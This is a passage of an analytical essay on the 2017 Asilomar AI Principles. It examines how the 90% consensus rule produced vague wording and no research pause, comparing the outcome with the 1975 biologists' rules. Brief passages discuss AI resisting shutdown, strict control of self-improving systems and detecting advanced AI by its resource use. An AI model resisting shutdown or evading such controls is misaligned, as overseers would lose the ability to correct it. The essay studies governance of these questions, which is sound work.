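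Alexander thought the conference created common knowledge that everyone valued research on AI goals, meaning that each person knew this, knew that the others knew it, and so on. Common knowledge matters for a taboo because people may stay silent only out of fear of what their colleagues think. But he added that the conference achieved this "in a way not entirely constrained by whether any such agreement actually existed". An appearance of agreement may make a subject safe to discuss, but it is a poor basis for asking people to give up experiments.

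Some of the technical discussions supported starting safety research early. Alexander describes a proposal for AI that treats its reward signal as incomplete evidence about what people want. Such a system would have less reason to resist someone who tried to switch it off, since that person might understand human values better than it did. Technical participants thought this was possible, but only after a fundamental redesign of reinforcement learning, the method of training systems through rewards. Alexander considered it a perfect example of a safety idea that researchers had to study early if the field was to adopt it.

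The subject did become more respectable. In IEEE Spectrum's *Max Tegmark on Superintelligent AI, Cosmic Apocalypse, and Life 3.0*, Tegmark recalled that the grant recipients' talks before the conference were full of equations and matrices. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist who attended, joked that a field has succeeded when its talks become boring. Metz (2018), in *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*, quoted Allan Dafoe, who studied AI governance at Oxford, as saying people could now discuss the risks of AI without seeming "lost in science fiction".

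AI scientists could accept the research without sharing the fear behind it. Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, signed the 2017 principles but told FLI that talk of superhuman AI was probably a distraction from job losses and from terrorists who might misuse AI. In March 2018, Etzioni, who had attended the conference, said that among AI scientists the case for worrying about superintelligence now was "very much a fringe argument". He may have underestimated his colleagues' concern, but a pause would have needed cooperation from people who shared his view.

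### Whether anyone proposed slowing down

Participants discussed the speed of AI progress. On Saturday afternoon Tegmark moderated a panel of Musk, Bostrom, Selman, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis of DeepMind, Jaan Tallinn, the inventor Ray Kurzweil, the philosopher David Chalmers and the writer Sam Harris. FLI put a recording online. *AI Superintelligence* (Pepping, 2017), a short note on the video, lists "How to slow it down" among the topics.

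The Trustless Computing Association's *AI leaders agree on urgent need for global governance and oversight* carelessly transcribes some of the remarks. It garbles Erik Brynjolfsson's name, for example, and gives Musk's words differently from Metz. The quotations are still useful, but they do not support the association's claim that all the panellists thought superintelligence might be only years or a decade away. According to Tegmark, the median guess in a poll at the meeting was that human-level AI was some decades away.

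Bostrom wanted AI to develop slowly but doubted that anyone could make that happen. He called the speed of progress "a fairly hard variable to change very much", because large forces were pushing on it and whoever reached superintelligence first would gain a huge advantage. He suggested ensuring that the leading developer was far enough ahead to slow down for a few months at the critical point. According to the Future of Humanity Institute, which he directed at Oxford, his conference talk covered how the problems of controlling and governing AI interact.

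His proposal differs considerably from a research pause, because it would apply to one developer, near the end, and would need no agreement from anyone else. It also gives a careful developer a reason to hurry in the meantime, since slowing down early might lose it the lead it would need to be cautious later.

Hassabis, who headed one of the few laboratories that a collective delay would have bound, came closer to proposing one. He said that the most capable developers should agree on safety protocols, or perhaps agree to verify their systems even if this took three years. He feared a "harmful race to the finish" in which developers cut corners on safety, and he expected coordination between governments to be hard. His suggestion identified who would delay and let them proceed once verification was complete, but it did not specify which systems they would hold back or what counted as verified.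 He was also talking about a future stage of AI.

Another speaker, unnamed in the association's account, said reluctantly that AI was a public risk and needed regulators, as aircraft, cars, drugs and food did. The speaker mentioned dealing with such regulators all the time, which would fit Musk. Metz, who also describes the panel, quotes Musk as saying, "We are headed toward either superintelligence or civilization ending." Someone who sees only those two outcomes has little reason to want an indefinite pause, but might still want to move more slowly. The association does not quote Russell.

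Alexander writes that, outside the panel, some of the lawyers and political scientists were also thinking about arms races, in which two evenly matched teams would both skip safety testing for fear of losing. He concluded that countries needed to regulate at home and cooperate abroad.

None of these accounts records a proposal to stop a named class of AI experiments until a stated condition was met. This is limited evidence that nobody proposed such a pause, because participants had accepted the rule of discretion and much of the discussion took place in breakout groups and over meals. If somebody did propose one, the published principles do not include it.

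### Legitimacy before restraint

The best argument for the organisers' approach is that a voluntary pause depends on the people who would have to stop working. The 1974 letter succeeded because its signatories included leading molecular biologists who did the research themselves and whose colleagues took them seriously. In AI, as Selman recalled, the early warnings came mostly from outside the field. An organisation that researchers associated with those warnings would have had far less authority than Berg to ask them to stop. If FLI had announced a conference on pausing AI, many sceptics would probably have stayed away, and the rest of the field could have dismissed the result as the view of a few worried outsiders.

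The biologists went from asking for guidelines to asking for a pause in about a year. They did not have to make their subject respectable first, because the people raising the alarm already had standing in the field. FLI was trying to give AI safety the standing that Berg's committee had from the start.

The case is weaker for commitments about the future. The organisers could have asked the laboratories to promise to run specified tests before going further once their systems reached a specified ability. Such a promise would not have interrupted any work in 2017. DeepMind's three founders were at the conference, as were Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI and senior executives of Google, so an agreement among a handful of people could have covered much of the most ambitious work. Hassabis had already outlined such a promise in public.

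Waiting also risked making agreement harder, because companies tend to be less willing to make promises as the money at stake grows. Selman's slides in 2015 already mentioned commercial interests "at a scale never seen before in our field". The biologists had written their rules before genetic engineering became an industry. The 2017 organisers brought the laboratories' leaders together while their most powerful systems were still research projects, and asked them which general statements they could support.

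It is unclear whether the laboratories would have accepted anything firmer. Nobody had a good test for the abilities that might trigger such a promise, and a vague trigger would have made it no firmer than a principle. The promise would also have lacked a compliance mechanism, though so did the biologists' letter. A refusal would at least have shown where the leading developers stood, but FLI might have lost some of the goodwill it had built over two years. The organisers had little reason to take that risk, because they wanted a statement of shared vision, and a disputed commitment would not have been one even if the most important laboratories had signed it.

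## How the 90% rule selected the 2017 principles

The organisers kept a principle only if at least 90% of the conference participants supported it, so just over a tenth of them could remove any principle from the list. That rule made a pause very hard to adopt. But the rule was applied at the end of a longer process, and both the organisers and the participants could drop or soften an idea before the final survey.

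### From the long list to the final survey

While planning the meeting, the organisers reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI and compiled a long list of views on how to manage the technology. According to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), they reduced the list to a set of principles by looking for "areas of overlap and potential simplification". FLI does not name the reports. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who attended the conference and signed the principles, compared them with earlier lists from Stanford, the White House and the engineers' association IEEE. In *Patrick Lin Interview* (Conn, 2017), he called FLI's work "something like a meta-analysis" of such proposals.

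Looking for overlap favoured ideas that many authors already shared, so a proposal that appeared in only one report had little chance of reaching the draft at this stage, however good the argument for it.

Before the conference, the organisers surveyed the attendees for improvements and additions to the list of principles, and revised it significantly in response. An attendee who wanted a pause could have suggested one then, or later at Asilomar, where small groups discussed the revised list. The groups wrote several new principles, improved existing ones and in several cases produced competing versions of the same principle.

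Scott Alexander wrote on Slate Star Codex that this stage amused him and that most of the drafts were "generic platitudes", such as the statement that everybody should benefit from AI. The Harvard professor who moderated his table explained the moral reasoning behind each suggestion and led the group to what seemed, in hindsight, the obviously correct answer. Friends at other tables described reactions from eye-rolling to deep emotional investment, and his girlfriend told him that some tables "did everything short of come to blows". Gizmodo also reported that discussions were often contentious. A proposal to stop particular experiments would probably have caused even more argument than these general statements did.

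Finally, the organisers surveyed all the attendees on each version of each principle. Twenty-three principles reached 90% agreement. FLI published its account of the process on 18 January 2017, ten days after the conference closed.

Offering rival versions of a principle probably favoured mild wording. People who want a strong version will usually accept a weaker one, but those who prefer the weaker one may reject the strong one. FLI does not say whether participants could support more than one version. If they could, the weaker version would tend to score higher. If they had to choose, two similar versions could split the vote and both fall short of 90%.

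The Future of Life Institute appears never to have published the earlier drafts, the competing versions or the survey results. Its account omits how many principles the organisers rejected and how many people answered the final survey. Its page of further discussion of the principles lists essays and interviews about the finished text, but no drafts.

The number of supporters a principle needed depended on how many attendees answered. If all 150 or so answered, it needed 135. If only 100 answered and the organisers counted only those answers, it needed 90, or 60% of the people at the conference.

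It is also unclear when the organisers chose the threshold. If they announced it in advance, the breakout groups had a reason to soften their wording. If they chose it after seeing the results, it determined what FLI published but could not have influenced the debate.

The 90% rule also applied to each principle separately. With 150 voters, a principle could pass with up to 15 people opposed. Across 23 principles, that allows 345 objections, so in theory every participant could have rejected at least two. That is very unlikely, but without the survey results nobody outside FLI can tell how many people supported the whole list.

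### An invented vote

Suppose 150 people from three camps vote on two proposals under a 90% rule. One is a deferral: "Nobody should train an AI system to redesign itself until an independent panel has approved a way to shut it down." The other is a general principle: "Developers should manage the risks of AI with appropriate care."

| Camp | Voters | For the deferral | For the general principle |
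|---|---|---|---|
| Worried about superintelligence | 60 | 55 | 58 |
| Doubtful that it is near | 60 | 20 | 56 |
| Concerned mainly with present harms | 30 | 15 | 29 |
| Total | 150 | 90 (60%) | 143 (95%) |

With the same votes, the meeting would adopt both proposals under simple majority rule but only the general principle under the 90% rule.

The deferral needs 45 more votes. Even if its supporters won over everyone else in the first and third camps, they would have only 110 votes and would still need 25 of the 40 doubters who opposed them. If they can't get those votes, they have to change the text. They could drop the independent panel, or ask developers only to "consider" a way to shut the system down. Each change may gain votes, but it also makes compliance harder for an outsider to check.

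Any 16 opponents can block either proposal, because they leave at most 134 supporters, or 89.3%. The general principle has seven opponents, so it would fail if nine more people turned against it. That could easily happen if someone tried to define "appropriate care". Some of the doubters would oppose the principle if the definition required outside inspectors, and some of the worried camp would oppose it if the definition required only what companies already do. Its sponsors are safest leaving the phrase undefined, so that each camp can read it in its own way.

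The rule also gives no weight to how strongly people feel. Sixteen people with mild reservations can defeat a proposal that 134 others think is essential. In a legislature, the 134 might offer the sixteen something in return for their votes, but FLI asked about each principle separately, which left little room for such bargains.

The real participants were at least as divided as these invented camps. Lin told Gizmodo that the meeting was "a standard-setting exercise in a field that has no cohesive identity". The problem also extends beyond Asilomar. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (2022) notes that different groups may agree on high-level principles such as privacy, fairness and autonomy, even though it is hard to decide what counts as a beneficial use of AI.

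### How opposing camps read the same words

Principle 19, which FLI titled "Capability Caution", opens with the words "There being no consensus". The drafters gave this disagreement as a reason to avoid strong assumptions about upper limits on what AI will be able to do.

Two signatories read this principle in almost opposite ways in comments that the Future of Life Institute published. Dan Weld agreed with it because, as a scientist, he opposed unjustified assumptions about anything, but it bothered him because he thought it implied that superhuman AI was an immediate danger. Roman Yampolskiy, who ran a cybersecurity laboratory at the University of Louisville, compared AI safety with cryptography, where researchers plan for the worst case. He concluded that people should assume AI will become "maximally capable" and prepare for that.

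The principle requires neither belief, and a laboratory could accept it without changing any of its experiments. The drafters would probably have lost people like Weld if they had written that superhuman AI might come soon, and people like Yampolskiy if they had written that AI would probably hit a limit. Weld's comment also shows that vague wording does not completely hide a disagreement. He could see the interpretation he disliked and signed anyway, perhaps because the text did not commit him to it.

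At least one of the people behind the principles, FLI co-founder Anthony Aguirre, thought openness to interpretation was an advantage. Principle 1 makes "beneficial intelligence" the goal of AI research, and when Gizmodo asked him about the vagueness of the phrase, he replied, "We hope people will interpret it in many ways." He wanted developers to think about the consequences of their tools as well as make them better, stronger and faster.

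Lin saw the same difficulty in Principle 21, which asks for efforts to reduce risks that are "commensurate with their expected impact". He told Conn that "commensurate" might refer to the probability of a disaster, the damage it would do, or the two multiplied together. He imagined a catastrophe that would affect everyone but had a probability of only 0.000001%. With about 7.5 billion people alive in 2017, someone who multiplied the two would get an expected loss of 75 lives, which might justify a modest effort. Someone who looked only at the damage would prepare for the end of humanity, and someone who looked only at the probability might do nothing, yet all three could vote for the principle. Lin also asked, "Who can object to the safety one?", referring to another principle, which asks that AI systems be safe and secure.

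### The weapons letter and Principle 18

FLI had published a much firmer demand in 2015. Its open letter on autonomous weapons called for a ban on offensive weapons that operate beyond meaningful human control. People might disagree about what counts as meaningful control, but a government that deployed a weapon with no human control would clearly violate the proposed ban.

Principle 18, written less than two years later, states only that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons "should be avoided", not who should avoid it or how. A campaigner could support it as a step towards a treaty, and a defence researcher could support it in the belief that one country's clear lead would discourage others from competing. Even a government that built such weapons could claim to follow the principle by saying it was deterring a race.

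Supporters of the principle also had different concerns. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told the Future of Life Institute that the arms race had already begun. He worried about "stupid AI" that could not tell soldiers from civilians. Stefano Ermon of Stanford said he did not want his own research to cause harm or start wars. Both men could support a sentence about avoiding an arms race, whatever laws they thought should follow.

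Organisers gathered support for the two texts in different ways. The organisers of a petition write the demand they want and publish it, and people who disagree don't sign. In a consensus survey, the organisers ask a fixed group of people, and each opponent counts against the proposal. The Future of Life Institute reports that tens of thousands of people signed its two open letters of 2015 and that more than 100,000 have signed its 2025 petition for a prohibition on superintelligence. Neither figure measures how many people would have voted against a ban.

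The conference participants chose the text by survey, and FLI then put it online for anyone to sign. FLI's page lists 1,200 AI and robotics researchers and 2,342 other signatories. These signatures show that the principles appealed to many people outside the conference, but not that 90% of the field supported them.

The threshold probably does not explain every difference between the letter and Principle 18. The letter had room to argue about one subject, while the principles covered 23 subjects in about a sentence each. Participants may also have preferred to leave a ban to diplomats. Lin mentioned to Conn that the United Nations had decided in December 2016 to hold meetings on whether to regulate killer robots. Still, a call for a ban fits in one sentence. If a breakout group proposed such a sentence, the missing survey results would show how close it came to 90%.

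### Near-unanimous agreement on specific rules

The 1975 meeting is the best evidence against blaming the 90% threshold for the vague wording of the 2017 principles. According to its organisers, the biologists there were almost unanimous about containment, yet they approved specific rules, so a demand for near-unanimity doesn't always lead to vague wording.

Taken as a whole, the 1975 rules would probably have passed FLI's 90% test. Apart from the news media, 134 people took part in the 1975 meeting. If Watson, Cohen and Lederberg were the only ones who opposed the final statement, about 98% supported it. That figure is only a rough guide, since some rules may have had less support than others. The biologists also had no fixed threshold to meet, so they could keep a disputed rule without winning over nearly everyone who disliked it.

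*Towards best practices in AGI safety* (2023) provides more recent evidence from the field of AI. It reports a survey sent to 92 experts from AI laboratories, universities and civil society, 51 of whom responded. Respondents rated their agreement with 50 statements about what laboratories trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or broadly capable AI, should do. On average, they agreed with every statement. Ninety-eight percent agreed that these laboratories should assess risks before deployment, test for dangerous capabilities, let third parties audit their models, restrict unsafe uses and carry out red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail.

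These practices are much more specific than most of the 2017 principles. An outsider can usually find out whether a company hired an auditor, though it is harder to find out whether the audit was any good. So AI experts can agree almost unanimously on fairly concrete measures.

The 98% figure has limits. The researchers chose whom to ask, 41 of the 92 did not reply, and the figure combines people who strongly agreed with people who only somewhat agreed. Respondents were also giving an opinion about what laboratories should do, without committing their own employers to do it. Most of these limits apply to the 2017 survey as well. FLI also chose its participants, and supporting a principle did not oblige anyone to act on it.

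Support for a measure may depend more on what people would have to give up than on how precise the measure is. A laboratory can hire an auditor or test for dangerous capabilities while its research continues. These measures take time and money and may delay a product, but they do not require researchers to give up a class of experiments. If the survey had asked about an open-ended halt to training, agreement might have been much lower. The 90% rule therefore made it difficult to adopt anything that more than a tenth of the participants thought they would lose by. Vague wording was the easiest way to avoid such losses, but not the only way.

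A conference can also produce firm wording by leaving the final decision to a smaller group. In April 2026, more than 100 experts met at Asilomar to discuss AI in nuclear and biological security. The conference's secretariat then adopted seven principles based on their discussions, and its statement mentions no vote or threshold. One principle in *The Asilomar Principles for Governing AI Applications in Nuclear and Biological Security* (Berke, Herzog and colleagues, 2026) is that AI systems must not initiate or authorise the use of nuclear weapons, which is precise enough to count as a rule. Although the secretariat was free to be specific, it left much of the rest as broad as the 2017 text, including a demand that the governance of AI be "globally inclusive".

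### What would have happened without an agreement

People who defend the 2017 process can reply that the two meetings faced different consequences if they failed to agree, and that those consequences affect how much people will accept. In 1975, failure could have left the pause in force or prompted politicians to write the rules. In 2017, if a principle failed to reach 90%, the organisers left it off a list.

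A researcher's vote on restrictions can depend on what happens if the group fails to agree, even if the researcher's opinion of the restrictions stays the same. Suppose a researcher values unrestricted work at 10, work under restrictions at 7, and a long pause or a harsh law at 2. The researcher should vote for the restrictions if failure to agree would lead to the pause or the law, but against them if unrestricted work would continue.

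The biologists could not be sure that failure would lead to a long pause or a harsh law. The pause was voluntary, so some laboratories might have gone back to work. Let *p* be the probability of a long pause or a harsh law after failure. The value of failure is then 2*p* + 10(1 − *p*), or 10 − 8*p*. This is less than 7 when *p* is greater than 3/8, so with these numbers a biologist would accept the restrictions if either outcome seemed more than 37.5% likely.

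The historical evidence fits this explanation fairly well. Blue and Hogan report that scientists later counted avoiding strict government regulation among the 1975 meeting's successes, which agrees with Cobb's account of why most participants accepted the rules. AI research had no formal safety regulations or standards in 2017, as Gizmodo noted, so sceptics at the conference could reject a proposal and carry on as before.

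The fallback explains why the biologists were willing to accept rules, but not why they were able to write them. A threat of legislation would have given the 2017 participants a reason to compromise, but they would still have had to decide which experiments were dangerous and what would make them safe. The explanation also fits poorly with the 2023 survey, whose respondents agreed on specific practices without the threat of a pause. Nothing they wanted depended on their answers, though they may have felt some pressure because the survey appeared two months after FLI called for a six-month pause, and some may have expected governments to act if laboratories did not.

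Berg's committee created much of the 1975 fallback with its letter of July 1974, without seeking the consent of 90% of molecular biologists. Like a petition, the letter came from people who already agreed. The pause was in force by the time the large meeting voted. FLI asked a divided group to agree while unrestricted research was still the default, so anyone who proposed a pause would have had to persuade nearly all the sceptics to give something up and get nothing they wanted in return.

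## What the 23 principles require

The text that passed the 90% survey is roughly 600 words long. Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) groups the principles into research issues (1 to 5), ethics and values (6 to 18) and longer-term issues (19 to 23). The table below paraphrases each principle and sorts it by what it demands. A goal is a result to aim for, a quality is something an AI system should have, conduct is something that people who fund, build or use AI should do, and a limit is a boundary that their work must stay within.

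| Principle | What it requires | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 1 Research Goal | Research should aim for beneficial intelligence, not undirected intelligence | Goal |
| 2 Research Funding | Investment in AI should come with money for research on its beneficial use | Conduct |
| 3 Science-Policy Link | Researchers and policymakers should have a healthy exchange | Conduct |
| 4 Research Culture | Researchers and developers should cooperate, trust each other and be open | Conduct |
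| 5 Race Avoidance | Development teams should cooperate so that nobody skimps on safety standards | Conduct |
| 6 Safety | Systems should be safe and secure for as long as they operate | Quality |
| 7 Failure Transparency | People should be able to find out why a system caused harm | Quality |
| 8 Judicial Transparency | A system involved in court decisions should give an explanation that a competent person can audit | Quality |
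| 9 Responsibility | Designers and builders share responsibility for the moral effects of advanced systems | Conduct |
| 10 Value Alignment | The goals and behaviour of highly autonomous systems should match human values | Quality |
| 11 Human Values | Systems should be compatible with dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | Quality |
| 12 Personal Privacy | People should have a right to control the data they generate | Goal |
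| 13 Liberty and Privacy | Applying AI to personal data must not unreasonably reduce people's liberty | Limit |
| 14 Shared Benefit | AI should benefit as many people as possible | Goal |
| 15 Shared Prosperity | Everyone should share in the wealth that AI creates | Goal |
| 16 Human Control | People should choose whether and how to delegate decisions to AI | Conduct |
| 17 Non-subversion | People who control highly advanced AI should use that power to improve civic life, not subvert it | Conduct |
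| 18 AI Arms Race | Countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons | Goal |
| 19 Capability Caution | People should not assume firm upper limits on what AI will be able to do | Conduct |
| 20 Importance | People should plan for advanced AI and manage it with care that matches its importance | Conduct |
| 21 Risks | People must plan for AI's risks and work to reduce them in proportion to their expected impact | Conduct |
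| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Systems built to improve or copy themselves rapidly must be under strict safety and control measures | Limit |
| 23 Common Good | Developers should build superintelligence only for widely shared ideals and everyone's benefit | Limit |

Ten of the 23 principles concern conduct, five set goals, five describe qualities of systems and three set limits. Some could be classified differently. Principle 17, for example, could count as a limit on how people use their power. But none of the 23 names a class of experiments that researchers should put off.

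The wording is mostly advisory. Only three principles, those on liberty, risks and self-improving systems, use "must". The table makes several others look firmer than they are by specifying who should act. In the original, prosperity "should be shared broadly" and an arms race "should be avoided", but neither principle specifies by whom.

Each of the three limits depends on a term the drafters left undefined: "unreasonably" in Principle 13, "strict" in Principle 22 and "widely shared" in Principle 23. Patrick Lin told Conn that Principle 23 might be the most ambitious on the list, since people would have to work out which values they share or decide whose ethics to follow. *Policy Paper on the Asilomar Principles on Artificial Intelligence* (Bartosch, Bauberger and colleagues, 2018), a critique published by the Federation of German Scientists, gives abortion as an example. More than a billion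 people support a woman's right to an abortion and more than a billion support the protection of unborn life, so both ideals are widely shared, but a superintelligence could hardly serve both.

In its preamble, FLI assumes that AI research will continue. It says AI's "continued development", guided by the principles, will bring "amazing opportunities". Bart Selman was more explicit when discussing the benefits of advanced AI in *Bart Selman Interview* (Conn, 2017): "It's not something we should stop." He wanted people to embrace it "in a well thought out manner".

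### The principles closest to a restriction

Five principles deal with hazards that a pause might also have addressed: competition between developers, unsafe systems, autonomous weapons, catastrophic risks and self-improving AI. A pause has to specify which acts it stops and until when, and its strength depends on whom it binds, who checks compliance and what happens after a breach. None of the five principles provides for checking compliance or sets consequences for a breach, so the table leaves out those two questions.

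| Principle | Which acts? | Who is bound? | Until when? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 Race Avoidance | Cutting corners on safety standards, which the text does not define | Teams developing AI systems | Not stated |
| 6 Safety | None; it describes the systems that developers should produce | Not stated | For as long as a system operates |
| 18 AI Arms Race | None in particular; a race consists of many acts by several countries | Not stated | Not stated |
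| 21 Risks | None; it requires planning and efforts to reduce risk | Not stated | Not stated |
| 22 Recursive Self-Improvement | Work on certain self-improving or self-copying systems without strict measures | Not stated | Not stated |

Principle 5 at least identifies the people who should act. But Bartosch and colleagues object that the safety standards it mentions did not yet exist, so a team could not tell whether it was cutting corners. They also doubt that goodwill among researchers would be enough. Few institutions pay researchers to trust and cooperate with each other, and someone who put cooperation ahead of an employer's profits or a government's security interests could lose a job or even go to prison. Lin thought cooperation would need a shared professional culture, which AI lacked. Doctors and lawyers have required training, licences and codes of ethics, whereas anyone who can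 write code can work as a programmer.

Under Principle 6, AI systems should be safe and secure, "and verifiably so where applicable and feasible". A developer who finds verification too difficult can therefore argue that it was not feasible and release the system anyway. Under a pause, the same developer would have to wait until verification became feasible. On the conference panel, Hassabis had suggested something like this for the leading developers.

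Dan Weld complained that Principle 18 did not have "any operational form". In the Future of Life Institute's *Dan Weld Interview*, he imagined two countries that each deny racing and blame the other, while one of them says it is only making its weapons more accurate. Selman said that whether countries can avoid an arms race may be a much harder question than whether they should. Bartosch and colleagues list six countries that were already developing autonomous weapons. The principle would not clearly require any of them to stop, although the institute's own 2015 letter had called for a ban.

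Principle 21 requires efforts "commensurate with" the expected impact of a risk, and Lin objected that nobody had specified how to measure this. Berg and colleagues had used the same word in 1975, when they wrote that whatever scale of risks people agreed on, there should be "a commensurate scale of containment". They then supplied a scale that biologists could use to look up which precautions were commensurate with an experiment's risk, whereas AI developers had no such scale.

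A developer could also follow Principle 21 and still cause a catastrophe because, as Bartosch and colleagues point out, efforts proportionate to a risk can fail. They argue that if a risk of catastrophe is more than negligible, people should act at once to avert it, not just plan. Weld, by contrast, endorsed the principle because he could not see how anyone would disagree with taking precautions, which suggests that it required little of him.

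### Principle 22 and the biologists' toxin genes

Principle 22 comes closest to limiting research. It covers AI systems "designed to recursively self-improve or self-replicate" in a way that could rapidly improve or multiply them, and it allows work on them only under "strict safety and control measures". Bartosch and colleagues, who found fault with most of the list, considered this wording appropriate. They regretted only that it lets the work continue under safety measures and does not consider a ban, though they admitted that some people might ignore a ban to gain an advantage.

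The 1975 statement has a clause with a similar purpose, which defers the cloning of toxin genes until better bacteria, vectors and containment exist.

Both texts would apply to the following hypothetical project. A company builds an AI system that designs cloning experiments, runs them in an automated laboratory and rewrites its own program after each round to do better in the next. The company uses it to put the gene for botulinum toxin into *E. coli*, hoping to develop a vaccine. The system runs on computers with no outside connection, and an engineer can switch it off. The laboratory has airlocks and filtered air, but its bacteria and containment are no better than those of 1975.

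The 1975 statement requires the project to wait because the DNA contains a toxin gene. The airlocks make no difference, since the statement defers such work at every level of containment. An inspector with a list of the company's DNA samples could establish this without judging the company's motives or its staff's skill.

Under Principle 22, the company and a critic could reach different answers. The company might say that its system does not improve itself recursively because it only adjusts how it plans experiments. Even if the company concedes this point, it can say that the improvement is too slow to count as rapid, or that an isolated computer and an off switch are strict measures. A critic might reply that strict measures would include outside inspectors and an engineer's approval of every rewrite. The principle's wording does not settle the disagreement, so in practice the company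 decides and the project goes ahead.

The difference persists if the project changes. If the company drops the toxin gene and joins DNA only from bacteria that exchange genes in nature, the 1975 statement generally allows the cloning in a laboratory with minimal containment. If the company instead makes its system improve ten times as fast, Principle 22 still requires strict measures, but it does not indicate whether the isolated computer and the off switch remain adequate.

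The biologists' text also left some matters to judgement. It deferred cultures of more than 10 litres only if the recombinant DNA could make products that might be harmful, and scientists may disagree about which products those are. Still, the statement was specific enough for a funder to enforce later. Principle 22 would have been difficult to enforce unless somebody first decided what "strict" meant.

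Weld observed that many of the principles would apply equally well to biotechnology or pesticides. Principle 22 would almost fit biotechnology. Bacteria copy themselves rapidly, so if the principle referred to bacteria carrying new genes, it would describe both what worried the biologists in 1975 and the general remedy they had in mind. The biologists then decided which measures each kind of experiment needed.

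### Gaps and inconsistencies in the text

Bill Hibbard, who writes about AI safety and had attended the Puerto Rico conference but not Asilomar, refused to sign. *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means* (Hibbard, 2017) calls the two principles on transparency "much too narrow". Principle 7 applies after an AI system has caused harm, and Principle 8 applies to judicial decisions. But advanced AI might affect people in ways too complex and subtle for them to perceive, and then nobody would know there was harm to explain. Hibbard wanted everyone to know the purpose and workings of all advanced AI systems.

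Hibbard thought the vague wording made this omission worse. People have conflicting interests and disagree about values, so someone has to decide which human values a system should match under Principles 10 and 11. The principles on shared benefit and prosperity might allow the owners of AI systems to become enormously wealthy while people who lose their jobs receive subsistence payments. Without transparency, he argued, the public would have to trust "technology elites" to resolve such ambiguities reasonably, and there were many historical examples of misplaced trust.

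Hibbard also proposed a way for governments to detect advanced AI systems, which use large amounts of computing power, network bandwidth and electricity, and need to interact with the world to learn. Governments could look for these signs, as they already look for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. His proposal, published less than a month after the conference, addresses who would check, which the principles closest to a restriction leave open. But he wanted to enforce disclosure and did not propose a pause. Electricity use might reveal that a large system existed, but not whether it was designed to improve itself.

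Principle 12 gives people control over the data they generate. Bartosch and colleagues point out that this excludes data that others collect about them, which the critics consider by far the larger part. If a shop's camera films a customer, for example, the shop can say that the customer did not generate the recording. Blue and Hogan make the same criticism.

Bartosch and colleagues also call Principle 1 illogical because it treats "undirected" and "beneficial" as opposites, when undirected research can turn out to be useful and carefully directed research can be harmful. Their objection to the wording is correct, but most readers would probably take the principle to mean that researchers should consider what AI is for as well as how capable it is. A more serious problem is who decides what counts as beneficial. Bartosch and colleagues note that autonomous weapons are very useful from their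 producers' point of view. Lin remarked that it is rare to benefit everybody, so the principle may imply that harming some groups is acceptable if the total benefit is large enough. He worried that this view of ethics was an unstated assumption of the principles on research goals and shared benefit.

Principle 7, that people should be able to find out why an AI system caused harm, would have been extremely restrictive if participants had taken it literally. According to Weld, deep neural networks, the basis of much recent progress, were notoriously difficult to understand, and nobody yet knew how far researchers could make them explainable. Bartosch and colleagues concluded that some errors would remain inexplicable. A strict reader would therefore have had to keep many such systems out of any use where they could do harm. At least 90% of the participants supported the principle, including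 people from companies that were already using neural networks in their products, so they probably understood it as an aspiration.

Principle 19 drew opposite criticisms. Weld disliked its hint of an immediate danger and saw a similar premise in Principle 21. Bartosch and colleagues thought Principle 19 was not cautious enough. They argued that if nobody knows whether AI with general abilities will arrive or how dangerous it might be, countries should agree on red lines in advance and enforce them. They based this on the European Union's precautionary principle, under which authorities may act against a serious hazard before the evidence is complete.

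They also wanted to reverse the 90% rule, arguing that a precautionary approach should require 90% approval to develop or use the technology. The reversal shows how much the rule favoured continuing research, but it would let a small minority block a project as easily as one could block a principle in 2017. The proposal also leaves open who would vote.

### Whether the details could come later

The principles have drawn 5,720 signatures despite the loose wording, according to the current total on FLI's page. *Asilomar Conference on Beneficial AI*, a wiki article, divides that total into 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 others. An older line on FLI's page, which lists 1,200 researchers and 2,342 others, appears to be out of date. Bartosch and colleagues report that more than 1,000 researchers and almost 2,000 other people, about half of the current total, signed within six weeks.

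Firm demands can attract many signatures. Future of Life Institute's *FLI Open Letters* lists 34,378 for the 2015 letter calling for a ban on certain autonomous weapons, and 31,810 for the 2023 letter calling for a pause. Publicity and timing affect these totals, so they are a poor measure of each demand's popularity. Still, they suggest that FLI could have found many supporters for a firmer text, even if it could not have persuaded 90% of the people at Asilomar.

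Several signatories knew the wording was imperfect. Weld was "a little bit torn" because he had concerns about the phrasing of many principles and thought some were much more important than others. He signed because he agreed with the spirit of the list and thought it important to move forward. Susan Schneider, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, called the principle on cooperation and trust "a nice ideal" in *Susan Schneider Interview* (Conn, 2017). She said some organisations, including governments, might not follow it, but she still thought it important to set out guidelines.

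Selman defended the principles more fully, arguing that AI had been a mainly academic subject with little direct effect on society, and that this was changing so fast that researchers and companies needed some guidance. He also valued the principles as a way to start a public discussion. He expected privacy, for example, to be "incredibly difficult" to protect, because people can combine several sources of data to identify someone in supposedly anonymous records. But he thought a principle could make policymakers aware of the problem before anyone had a solution. He was similarly pleased that researchers wanted to build systems with moral principles, "even if we don't know quite what they are".

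Lin agreed that the principles were a beginning and would take work to clarify. He said norms can influence behaviour without precise laws and are "much better than nothing", but warned that people would be "in for a rough ride" if principles were their main line of defence. Even Bartosch and colleagues called the list an excellent starting point for discussion, though not a suitable framework for setting limits or enforcing them.

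A young field has good reason to leave details until later. A precise rule about self-improving AI written in 2017 might have described the wrong systems or prohibited harmless ones. General principles can also lead to specific rules. In their statement, for example, the biologists started from two principles about containment and worked out rules for particular experiments.

But when the biologists wrote their rules, Berg and colleagues admitted that they could not estimate the dangers accurately or foresee every experiment. They described their risk categories as interim, expected to move experiments up or down as knowledge improved, and suggested annual workshops to reassess them. The 2017 participants could have done something similar with Principle 22 by listing a few measures for self-improving systems and setting a date to review them. The published principles do not set a timetable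 for adding such details or assign the task to anyone.

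## The argument that AI in 2017 offered nothing to pause

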